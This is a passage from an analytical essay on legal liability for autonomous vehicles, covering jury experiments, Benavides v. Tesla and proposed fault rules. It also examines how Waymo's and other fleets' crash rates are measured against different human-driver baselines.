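*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, on whether people blame software more than human drivers. Participants read about crashes in which another party was at fault and the blameless vehicle was either autonomous or human-driven. They considered the autonomous vehicle's company more liable than either a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car. The autonomous vehicle drew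 more of their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done differently. This is close to what Marchant and Bazzi predicted, although the participants gave individual opinions and did not deliberate as a jury.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) studied crashes in which the vehicle itself made the mistake. People blamed both human drivers and autonomous vehicles less when the situation was harder, but blamed autonomous vehicles more overall.

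The result changes when a person and a machine share the driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about a car that killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car and a secondary driver could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so that both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

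That finding helps companies that sell driver-assistance systems more than it helps driverless taxi companies. A driverless taxi's passenger has no controls and has made no mistake, so a jury can't shift blame to the passenger. It can still blame a person outside the taxi, but De Freitas and colleagues tested that situation, and their participants judged the company harshly.

Punitive damages can depend on how a company made its safety decisions as well as on who started the crash. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to decide hypothetical cases against companies. They tended to award more in punitive damages when a company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save, and a company that had put a higher value on a life could pay more. Developers of driving software have to decide which of thousands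 of rare hazards to work on first, and a jury could see a sensible written analysis of those choices as a decision to let someone die.

Marchant and Bazzi also identified reasons for jurors to be lenient. Jurors might punish a company less if evidence shows that its vehicles prevent many crashes, even if that evidence has little bearing on whether the design was defective. Meeting a recognised safety standard could also help. They advised companies to admit that their vehicles will sometimes make mistakes, because jurors are harsh when a product hurts someone after its maker overpromised.

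### Benavides v. Tesla

One real jury has decided how much of the blame for a crash belonged to the driver and how much to the driver-assistance company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires constant supervision. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

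The victims' side did not have to show that Tesla's system was the only cause. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features. One would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened, another would have used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the third would have braked automatically for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

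Tesla's marketing was also part of the case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, written before the trial, describes a 2016 promotional video whose caption claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage later turned out to be staged.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to USA TODAY's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict*. Like people in the shared-control experiment, it put most of the blame on the human driver, McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. If the verdict stands, Tesla will pay about $243 million, almost twice the value of the whole loss.

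The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that holding Tesla liable would punish innovation. It contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make cars stop for no reason and get hit from behind. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the technology available when the manufacturer built the product. These objections are reasonable against the claim about braking, but weaker against the claim that Tesla should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, because the company could have done that without building a car that could avoid every hazard.

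In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not face punitive damages when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

Three state attorneys general also support Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They want the appeal court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million, still more than the value of all the harm. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, objects that a cap would weaken the main way of making Tesla pay for overselling its systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla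 Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

One verdict is weak evidence about the average case. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023. Tesla has also settled many cases, including one over a car that hit a fire engine on a California freeway (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The terms are confidential, so we can't infer from them how a jury would have divided the blame.

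Nobody in a driverless taxi could be assigned a share of the fault, as McGee was assigned 67 percent in *Benavides*. If a taxi ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, the company would probably pay all the compensation. *Benavides* is still relevant to these taxis because the jury was willing to make a company pay for not guarding against another person's carelessness.

### If the company always pays

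Lawmakers could respond to these difficulties by making the company pay for every crash its vehicles were in. Trials would be simpler, but other people on the road would have less reason to be careful. Most crashes between two road users depend on the care taken by both, so a good rule has to give both a reason to be careful. Talley (2019) studied this problem using a standard economic model of accidents in *Automatorts*, a draft later developed with Ezra Friedman.

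Suppose Ben, the driver from the first example, approaches a junction that a driverless taxi is about to cross. Slowing down would cost him 1 cent in lost time and reduce his expected injury costs from 6 cents to 2. He ought to slow down, since that would prevent 4 cents of expected harm for 1 cent. In the table, the taxi's software meets the legal standard, and a jury would put 40 percent of the blame on Ben if he didn't slow down.

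| Rule | Ben's cost if he does not slow down | Ben's cost if he slows down | Who bears the remaining 2 cents of harm if he slows down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company always pays | 0 cents | 1 cent | Company |
| Strict liability with comparative fault | 2.4 cents | 1 cent | Company |
| Negligence | 6 cents | 3 cents | Ben |

If the company always pays, Ben saves a cent by being careless. Comparative fault corrects this by making a careless driver bear part of his own loss. In the example, it works as long as the jury would assign him more than about a sixth of the blame. A negligence rule also makes him careful, because a company that met the standard would owe him nothing.

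The last column matters for how many autonomous vehicles reach the road. Some crashes happen even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability with comparative fault, the company pays for these crashes. A careful human driver is judged under negligence and doesn't pay, so the victim bears the cost. Talley concluded that this difference would discourage people from adopting autonomous vehicles. Comparative fault can therefore make other drivers careful again, but the safer car is still at a disadvantage. Applying negligence to both kinds of vehicle would remove more of that disadvantage, but would leave victims of these crashes without compensation.

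States differ in how they treat a careless victim. In California and New York, a victim who is 40 percent to blame recovers 60 percent of the loss, and one who is 95 percent to blame can still recover 5 percent. In most states, a victim who bears more than about half the blame gets nothing. A few, including Alabama, Maryland and Virginia, let a negligent defendant avoid paying if the victim was negligent at all. The speeding driver in Scottsdale would have little or no claim under any of these rules. Talley also found a few states whose product liability law comes close to strict liability with no defence based on the victim's carelessness. Drivers in those states have the weakest financial reason to be careful around autonomous vehicles.

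People also have other reasons to be careful. Damages can't undo a broken spine, so few drivers would run a red light because a company would pay the hospital bill. The rule probably has the most effect on small risks, such as following a taxi too closely, where the likely result is a dented bumper.

People may also take less care around autonomous vehicles because the vehicles are good at avoiding them. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) describes a model by Chatterjee and Davis in which drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as autonomous cars become common. Millard-Ball's 2016 study predicts that pedestrians will step out in front of autonomous cars because they expect them to stop. Di and colleagues also found in simulations that human drivers could become less careful once they thought the roads were safer, offsetting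 some of the benefit. These studies predict how people would respond to incentives, but they do not measure how drivers behave near real autonomous cars such as Waymo taxis.

A driver can respond this way only after recognising the other vehicle as autonomous. This is easy while the sensors stick out of the roof but may become harder as they shrink. Talley thought that where sensors are visible, the law could set a different standard of care for people near autonomous vehicles. Depending on the situation, the best standard could be higher or lower than the usual one.

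An obvious formula for dividing blame can make the more careful party pay more. It measures how far each party was from the required level of care and divides the loss in the same proportions. If the required level is 10 and two drivers score 6 and 8, they fall short by 4 and 2, so the first pays two-thirds. But if a human scores 12 and an autonomous vehicle scores 18, they exceed the standard by 2 and 8, and the same formula makes the more careful vehicle pay 80 percent. Di and colleagues identified this flaw in earlier work and proposed a different formula. The flaw would matter most for autonomous vehicles, which may often be well above the standard when someone else hits them.

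### Judging conduct by the rules of the road

The legal scholar Richard Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that courts decide most crash cases without examining vehicle design. They would ask only whether each vehicle obeyed the rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights and giving way when turning left, and not how attentive the driver was or how well the engineers had trained the software. Epstein compared this to baseball, where the umpire decides whether a player's foot was on the base and ignores how hard the player tried.

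| Did the taxi obey the rules? | Did the other driver obey the rules? | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Each bears their own losses, unless a third party forced the collision |
| Yes | No | The other driver |
| No | Yes | The company |
| No | No | They divide the losses, equally or by share of blame |

Epstein called this strict liability because trying to obey the rules is no excuse for breaking them. But there is usually no liability when a taxi obeys the rules, so the term here does not mean paying for all harm caused. American courts already do something similar when they treat a traffic violation as negligence in itself.

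Under the proposal, if a driverless taxi turned left across Ben's path, he would only have to show that it failed to give way. He would not need to hire engineers to describe better software, so he could afford to claim for a broken wrist or a dented door. The company would probably pay for more of the small crashes that its taxis start. But it would pay for far fewer of the crashes that others start, because if Ben ran a red light, he could not argue that the taxi should have avoided him.

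Each autonomous vehicle would also carry an identifier naming one company able to pay for its crashes. That company would compensate the victim and then recover money from suppliers if a faulty part caused the crash. Product liability would remain as a second source of compensation. Epstein would treat passengers differently from strangers, because passengers have a contract with the company, and that contract can set its own terms.

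The proposal would save courts a great deal of work, because deciding whether software was careful may require searching millions of lines of code. Epstein pointed out that making the company prove it was careful does not avoid the search, since the company would then search the code for evidence in its favour. Courts also hold new drivers to the same standard as experienced ones, because other people on the road can't tell who is driving. The same reasoning supports using one set of rules for people and software.

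But traffic rules do not settle every case. If the speed limit is 70 and everyone else is driving at 80, an autonomous vehicle may create danger by obeying the limit, but it breaks the law if it keeps up. Epstein suggested bringing limits closer to the speeds people actually drive, but admitted that this is hard.

A more serious problem, which Dawid and colleagues found in their model, is that a company that isn't liable for crashes caused by other people's mistakes doesn't lower its liability costs by preventing them. The lawsuits that Marchant and Bazzi fear would at least give companies a financial reason to prevent those crashes.

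Epstein addressed this problem with an exception known in older cases as "last clear chance". A driver who knows that someone else has made a mistake must try to prevent the harm if possible. A court would presume in favour of a driver who acted in good faith, and would not require the choice that looks best in hindsight.

The Tempe crash shows that this exception would be hard to apply to software. Herzberg was crossing illegally, but the car had detected her six seconds before the crash. If detection counts as knowledge, an autonomous vehicle will be treated as knowing about nearly every danger before a crash, and the exception will cover most of the cases that Marchant and Bazzi worried about. If a court also requires the software to have recognised that a collision was likely, a company whose software is slow to recognise danger could escape liability. The court can't use good faith to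 choose between these two tests, because software has no intentions to examine. It would have to judge the software's design by deciding how quickly competent software should recognise a person with a bicycle.

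## Safer than which driver: choosing and measuring the human baseline

A court that asks how quickly competent software should recognise a person with a bicycle needs something to compare the software with, and so does anyone who claims that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. Human drivers range from sober professionals to drunk teenagers, so a fleet can be safer than the teenagers and still be more dangerous than the professionals.

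### Five possible baselines

The usual baseline is the average driver. Researchers divide all the crashes that human drivers have in an area by all the miles they drive there, including the miles they drive drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo uses this baseline in its published safety data because it wants to estimate how its cars change the number of crashes on today's roads, where some people drive drunk. Critics, including Streetsblog in *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), consider this test too easy.

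A stricter baseline is a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo compares its software with such a driver in simulations, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate on real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. This driver would still crash fairly often. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, found that driver error was the final failure in more than nine out of ten crashes. But only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that an autonomous vehicle would avoid simply by seeing better and never being incapacitated. Whether it avoids the rest depends on how engineers program it to drive.

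Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make autonomous vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already judges human drivers by that benchmark. The government published draft principles in June 2026. According to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, they cover vehicle control, hazard perception, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed in September, and Parliament should receive a final version in 2027. These themes describe good driving without specifying a number of crashes, so an official still has to decide what evidence would show that a fleet meets the standard.

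The baseline that matters most for the argument about liability is the driver whom the autonomous vehicle replaces, because a driverless trip prevents the harm that this driver would have caused on the same trip. That driver may be an Uber driver, or the passenger, who may have been drinking. Waymo notes that no public source gives crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so most studies use the average driver instead.

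The remaining candidate for the baseline is the best autonomous system on the road. Marchant and Bazzi expected courts to prefer this comparison, and it is the hardest standard for a new company to meet.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers cover 10 percent of the miles and crash 13 times per million, while everyone else crashes 3 times per million. A new driverless fleet has 3.2 injury crashes per million miles. These figures are invented, but the impaired drivers' share of crashes, about a third, is similar to the share IIHS attributed to poor perception and incapacity.

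| Baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | The fleet, with 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average driver | 4.0 | 20% fewer |
| Ride-hailing driver it replaces | 3.6 | 11% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver | 3.0 | 7% more |
| Careful and competent driver | 2.5 | 28% more |
| Best autonomous fleet | 0.8 | Four times as many |

A regulator who required this fleet to match sober drivers' crash rate would keep it off the road, even though it would prevent 0.8 injury crashes for every million miles of average human driving it replaced. The benefit also varies with the time of day, because a ride at one in the morning that replaces a drunk driver cuts the rate from 13 injury crashes per million miles to 3.2, while one at eight in the morning may replace a sober commuter and slightly increase the risk.

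Stricter baselines, such as those that exclude drunk drivers, are more useful for judging conduct, because the fact that some people drive drunk does not excuse an autonomous taxi that runs a red light and hits someone.

### Comparing like with like

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine comparing a new autonomous vehicle on empty city streets in good weather with an average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who also drives on dangerous country roads, at twilight and in snow. The autonomous vehicle would have fewer crashes even if its software drove no better than a person.

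The type of road alone makes a large difference to the human baseline. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, report that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An 82 percent reduction in crashes is a difference of similar size, a factor of between five and six, so a baseline drawn from the wrong type of road could produce most of it.

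Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers using crash records from the counties where it operates, and excludes freeway driving for both. Its human baseline ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Crash rates also differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most.

A human baseline built from public mileage figures can't be adjusted for time of day, because those figures are annual averages. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night, so a fleet that works mostly at night drives in riskier conditions than the baseline reflects. But empty streets also have fewer things to hit. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) thought that early driverless fleets in San Francisco had benefited from running mainly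 at night.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem. Companies must report even minor crashes of autonomous vehicles to NHTSA, and they risk penalties if they leave any out. Human drivers often exchange phone numbers and leave without calling the police. Federal estimates that Waymo cites suggest that police never hear about 60 percent of human drivers' crashes that only damage property, or about 32 percent of those that injure someone. Comparing all reported crashes of autonomous vehicles with only the human crashes that police record would make autonomous vehicles look far more dangerous than they are.

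Researchers can correct for this by adjusting either the human crash data or the autonomous vehicles' data. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half to account for the missing 32 percent. Without this correction, its 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may be wrong for particular cities. IIHS instead removed the autonomous vehicles' minor crashes, as the next part describes.

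Comparisons of human and driverless crash rates should count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two human drivers cover 100 miles each and hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless taxi covers 100 miles and a human driver hits it, the fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes makes the taxi seem twice as dangerous, even though every vehicle in the example crashed once per 100 miles. For the whole United States in 2022, counting vehicles raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

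Fleet companies also tow any crashed car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal crash reports from all the companies, reports 791 crashes in which only the autonomous vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the difference, because the autonomous vehicle is usually the one standing still when the crash happens. A study that treats towing as a sign of a serious crash will therefore overcount serious crashes involving autonomous vehicles.

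Empty cars have the opposite effect. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Among 167 of the more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent injured someone, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. When Jang counted only occupied autonomous vehicles, the injury rate rose from 28 to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap with human drivers. However, the occupied trips may also have differed in route, speed or time of day.

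No one can be hurt in an empty seat, so a comparison meant to count harm should include empty seats. They make the comparison misleading only when it is used to measure driving skill. Waymo argues that skill must explain much of its advantage, because its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and its advantage is as large for crashes that inflate an airbag as for injury crashes.

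But empty miles reduce the safety benefit per trip. If a taxi drives 3 miles to reach a passenger who wants to go 5, it covers 8 miles to replace 5 miles in the passenger's own car. An 82 percent reduction per mile is then a 71 percent reduction per trip. The adjustment is smaller when the taxi replaces an ordinary Uber, because Uber drivers also drive without passengers between trips.

### Claims instead of crashes

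Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties. People file liability claims only when they think a vehicle's driver, owner or maker owes them money, so claims reflect what a company may have to pay more closely than crash counts do. They also include incidents that nobody reported to the police.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on an early study comparing insurance claims for driverless cars and human drivers. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles. Human drivers insured in the same areas had 3.26 property damage claims per million miles. Chen and Shladover noted two weaknesses. Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers drove, and it combined data from San Francisco and Phoenix, although driving is very different in the two cities.

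A later study of 25 million miles also addressed the age of the cars. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. This implies that the newer human-driven cars had perhaps 10 to 25 percent fewer claims than human-driven cars overall. Newer cars are therefore safer, but car age can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

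Claim counts are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company that pays people quickly and directly might have fewer formal claims, while a rich company might attract weak ones. A crash that is entirely another driver's fault may lead to no claim against the taxi. The claims studies therefore can't replace a count of everyone hurt.

### The results from 2026

Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human baseline of 3.77. Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, even if someone else caused it. Like police records of human drivers, the analysis leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the car. For example, if a Waymo car brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it hit only each other, the crash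 is not counted.

In a separate IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. They then read the written description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would report a crash in which an airbag inflated, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left.

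Only 22 percent passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human supervisor, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The last column below gives a 95 percent interval for each result, calculated from the number of crashes or claims and assuming they happen independently. These intervals cover only chance variation, and errors in the human baseline could be larger.

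| Study | Driverless miles | What it counts | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–76% |
| Swiss Re, first study | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 76% | 29–95% |

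The difference between 82 and 68 percent comes mostly from what each study counted. Many crashes that a person would report to the police injure nobody. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, even though the two studies dealt with under-reporting in different ways.

Waymo and IIHS report different results for San Francisco. Waymo's injury crashes there were 90 percent below the human baseline. Outside the serious-injury category, its second-largest reduction among the five areas was 87 percent in Atlanta, and its smallest was 65 percent in Los Angeles. IIHS found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If San Francisco police record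 few minor collisions between human drivers, the recorded human rate will be too low for all but the most severe crashes. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers, but the company had driven few miles there by 2024. Waymo's later data show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

The IIHS method also depends on the companies' own descriptions. When Jang had a language model classify similar descriptions, it rated 20 of 112 crashes with an inflated airbag as not worth reporting, because none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. It also recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which other data showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck something. Human readers may do better, particularly if they check the rest of each report, but they can't notice a fact that the company left out.

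Waymo is probably also safer than a sober, attentive driver, though nobody has measured this directly. If removing impaired and inattentive driving cut the human crash rate by a third, Waymo would still have about 73 percent fewer injury crashes, and the IIHS reduction would be about 52 percent. A one-third cut is probably generous to human drivers, because the miles they drove while impaired or inattentive would drop out of the calculation too.

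### What the data can show about deaths

Deaths are too rare for a direct comparison. Koopman and Widen cite a national average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Halving the risk would reduce that to about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive roughly 1.2 billion miles before the result was statistically clear.

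Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it does not report them separately. It includes them among crashes with a serious injury or worse, of which it had about three when human drivers would have had about 58. That suggests fewer deaths, if deaths fall along with serious injuries. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and sets a case aside as unknown if it can't get the report in time. But there are so few serious crashes that two more would lower the estimated reduction from 95 to about 91 percent.

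Simulations offer some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but the test used only situations in which people had failed, so it could not show how often the software would kill someone in a situation that people handle easily.

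Koopman and Widen's main concern about predicting deaths is that software failures may come in clusters, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A bad update could give every car in a fleet the same fault on the same night, and a power cut that knocks out traffic lights could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Even 200 million uneventful miles give little warning of such an event, and the ranges in the table above assume that it does not happen.

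### One company's record and another's

Most of what researchers know about driverless safety concerns Waymo. NHTSA makes companies report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage nationwide. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

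Statistics that seem to cover the whole industry may come almost entirely from one company. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver when it reports a driverless crash, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only the reports marked "None" would get 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

California published mileage for two companies, and their records were very different. Chen and Shladover compared both companies with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, counting all reported crashes, including minor ones.

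| Drivers in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo driverless, 2022–2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise driverless, 2022–2023 | 727,000 | 44 | 60.5 |

Chen and Shladover warned that these samples were too small to show whether autonomous vehicles were safer than people. Uber drivers also probably failed to report some minor crashes, which would make both driverless fleets look worse by comparison. But Waymo and Cruise had to follow the same federal reporting rules in the same city, and Cruise crashed about four times as often as Waymo. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though differences in neighbourhoods or working hours could explain some of it.

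Cruise used another baseline, human ride-hailing drivers, and said it had 65 percent fewer collisions than they did. A University of Michigan study put those drivers' rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles, which is four times the rate that Uber's own reports imply. The Cruise crash rate in the table is 7 percent lower than the Michigan figure but almost four times the rate implied by Uber's reports. Chen and Shladover thought the Michigan study might have counted some crashes twice, while Uber's reports may have missed many, so the true human rate is probably between the two.

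A regulator or insurer should therefore be wary of a new company that cites Waymo's results. Companies use different sensors, software and operating rules, so whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers depends on the record of the particular fleet. Some of the few figures on other companies are favorable. Jang estimated that, in rear-end crashes outside the dominant operator's fleet, the autonomous vehicle was the one that hit the other vehicle from behind about a seventh as often as a human driver. The interval ran from zero to almost half because there were so few crashes.

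### Objections to judging by the average

Koopman and Widen agree that autonomous vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough because a lower total can hide several problems. They illustrate these problems with deliberately extreme examples.

Autonomous vehicles might move risk from one group to another. If road deaths fell by half but every person killed was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would call that a success. Koopman and Widen also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought the public might reject a vehicle that saved 1,000 occupants and killed 100 more pedestrians. The pedestrians would bear a new risk for the benefit of people who chose to ride. A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, regardless of the change in total harm.

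Waymo's data show no such shift among the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 93 percent with pedestrians, 86 percent with cyclists and 82 percent with motorcyclists, and each drop was at least as large as the drop in injury crashes overall. But too few crashes remain to compare smaller groups. Waymo had about seven injury crashes with pedestrians, for example, which is too few to tell whether its cars are worse at noticing wheelchair users or road workers. In Britain, PACTS (2024), a transport safety council that advises Parliament, reported that the government planned to include a fairness principle so that autonomous vehicles would not make vulnerable road users worse off.

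A good average safety record might also excuse careless driving in a particular crash. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but all the remaining deaths happen because autonomous vehicles roll through stop signs. A person with a perfect 40-year driving record is still held responsible for running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and they want the law to judge a computer's driving the same way.

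Companies could also make their record look better by leaving out crashes that were not their fault. If a fleet braked so unpredictably that other drivers ran into it twice as often as they run into human drivers, the drivers behind would take the blame, but more people would get hurt. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it is to blame for and on all crashes. Waymo seems to do both on rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars ran into another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 percent less often.

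A test based on a fleet's average safety gives the company no reason to fix a recurring fault if the fleet is already safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet injures 100 people a year when human drivers would have injured 500, and 30 of the 100 injuries come from one fault that engineers could fix for $1 million. The fleet would pass the test with or without the repair. American safety regulators order or negotiate recalls of specific features rather than relying on the average, and California's freeway ban on Waymo concerned only how its cars behaved at closed roads.

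Koopman and Widen use "risk subsidy" to mean a safety gain from the car that hides a safety loss from the software. Suppose a new car with automatic emergency braking is much safer than the average old car, but its maker adds software that drives it slightly worse than a person would. The car with the software is still safer than average, but people would be safer driving it themselves. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Goodall of a driver-assistance system, in which the estimated crash rate was 11 percent higher with the system on than off, although both rates were well below the national average. Waymo's claims results against newer cars make a large risk subsidy unlikely in its case. It would be harder to rule out for a fleet that was only 10 percent safer than the average.

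### The cost of waiting

The best reply to these objections is that people are dying while regulators wait for something better. Colorado DOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complaining in July 2026 that the public expects autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Waymo cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Groves, which compared launching a slightly safer system now with waiting years for a much safer one. Launching early prevented more harm under the assumptions RAND tested. Koopman and Widen identify this study as the source of the popular idea that companies should launch once their cars are 10 percent safer.

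Suppose a fleet could replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, over which human drivers would have had 400 injury crashes. Today's software is 10 percent safer than human drivers, and in five years it will be 80 percent safer. Launching now would prevent 40 injury crashes a year, or 200 before the better version arrives.

Koopman and Widen would reply that an early launch can backfire. A few shocking crashes could turn the public or regulators against the fleet and keep all its cars off the road for the year in which the better version was due. The delay would then allow 320 injury crashes that the better version would have prevented, more than the early launch had prevented. Cruise lost its permits after one such crash and the company's response to it. Early driving could also bring the better version forward by a year, since engineers learn from real traffic. That would prevent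 another 280 injury crashes, because the better version would prevent 320 that year and the early version only 40. Nobody knows which effect is typically larger.

The rule of launching at 10 percent safer also has a practical flaw, because a company can't know on launch day that it has met the condition. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 100 million miles before anyone could distinguish a 10 percent improvement from luck. Until then, the company has to rely on simulations, supervised testing and safety engineering. For this reason, Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards before launch, as makers of other dangerous technology do.

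The reply is much stronger for a fleet with a proven record. By Waymo's figures, a rule that kept its cars from replacing 100 million miles of average human driving would allow about 310 injury crashes that the cars would have prevented. None of the problems Koopman and Widen describe seems large enough to outweigh that for Waymo today. But some of their demands don't require delaying deployment. A regulator can let a fleet operate and still order the company to fix a recurring fault, and a court can make the company pay for running a red light without taking its cars off the road. Those payments affect how many cars the company can afford to run.

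### Why the comparison changes over time

Waymo combines the crashes of every software version it has used since it began driving without human supervisors. It needs the large total to get precise results, and recent miles make up a growing part of it, but a bad update can still barely change the combined results. If a new version drove 10 million miles with twice Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes, it would cause about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall to slightly below 82 percent. The company's engineers might notice the problem quickly, but someone reading the published average would not.

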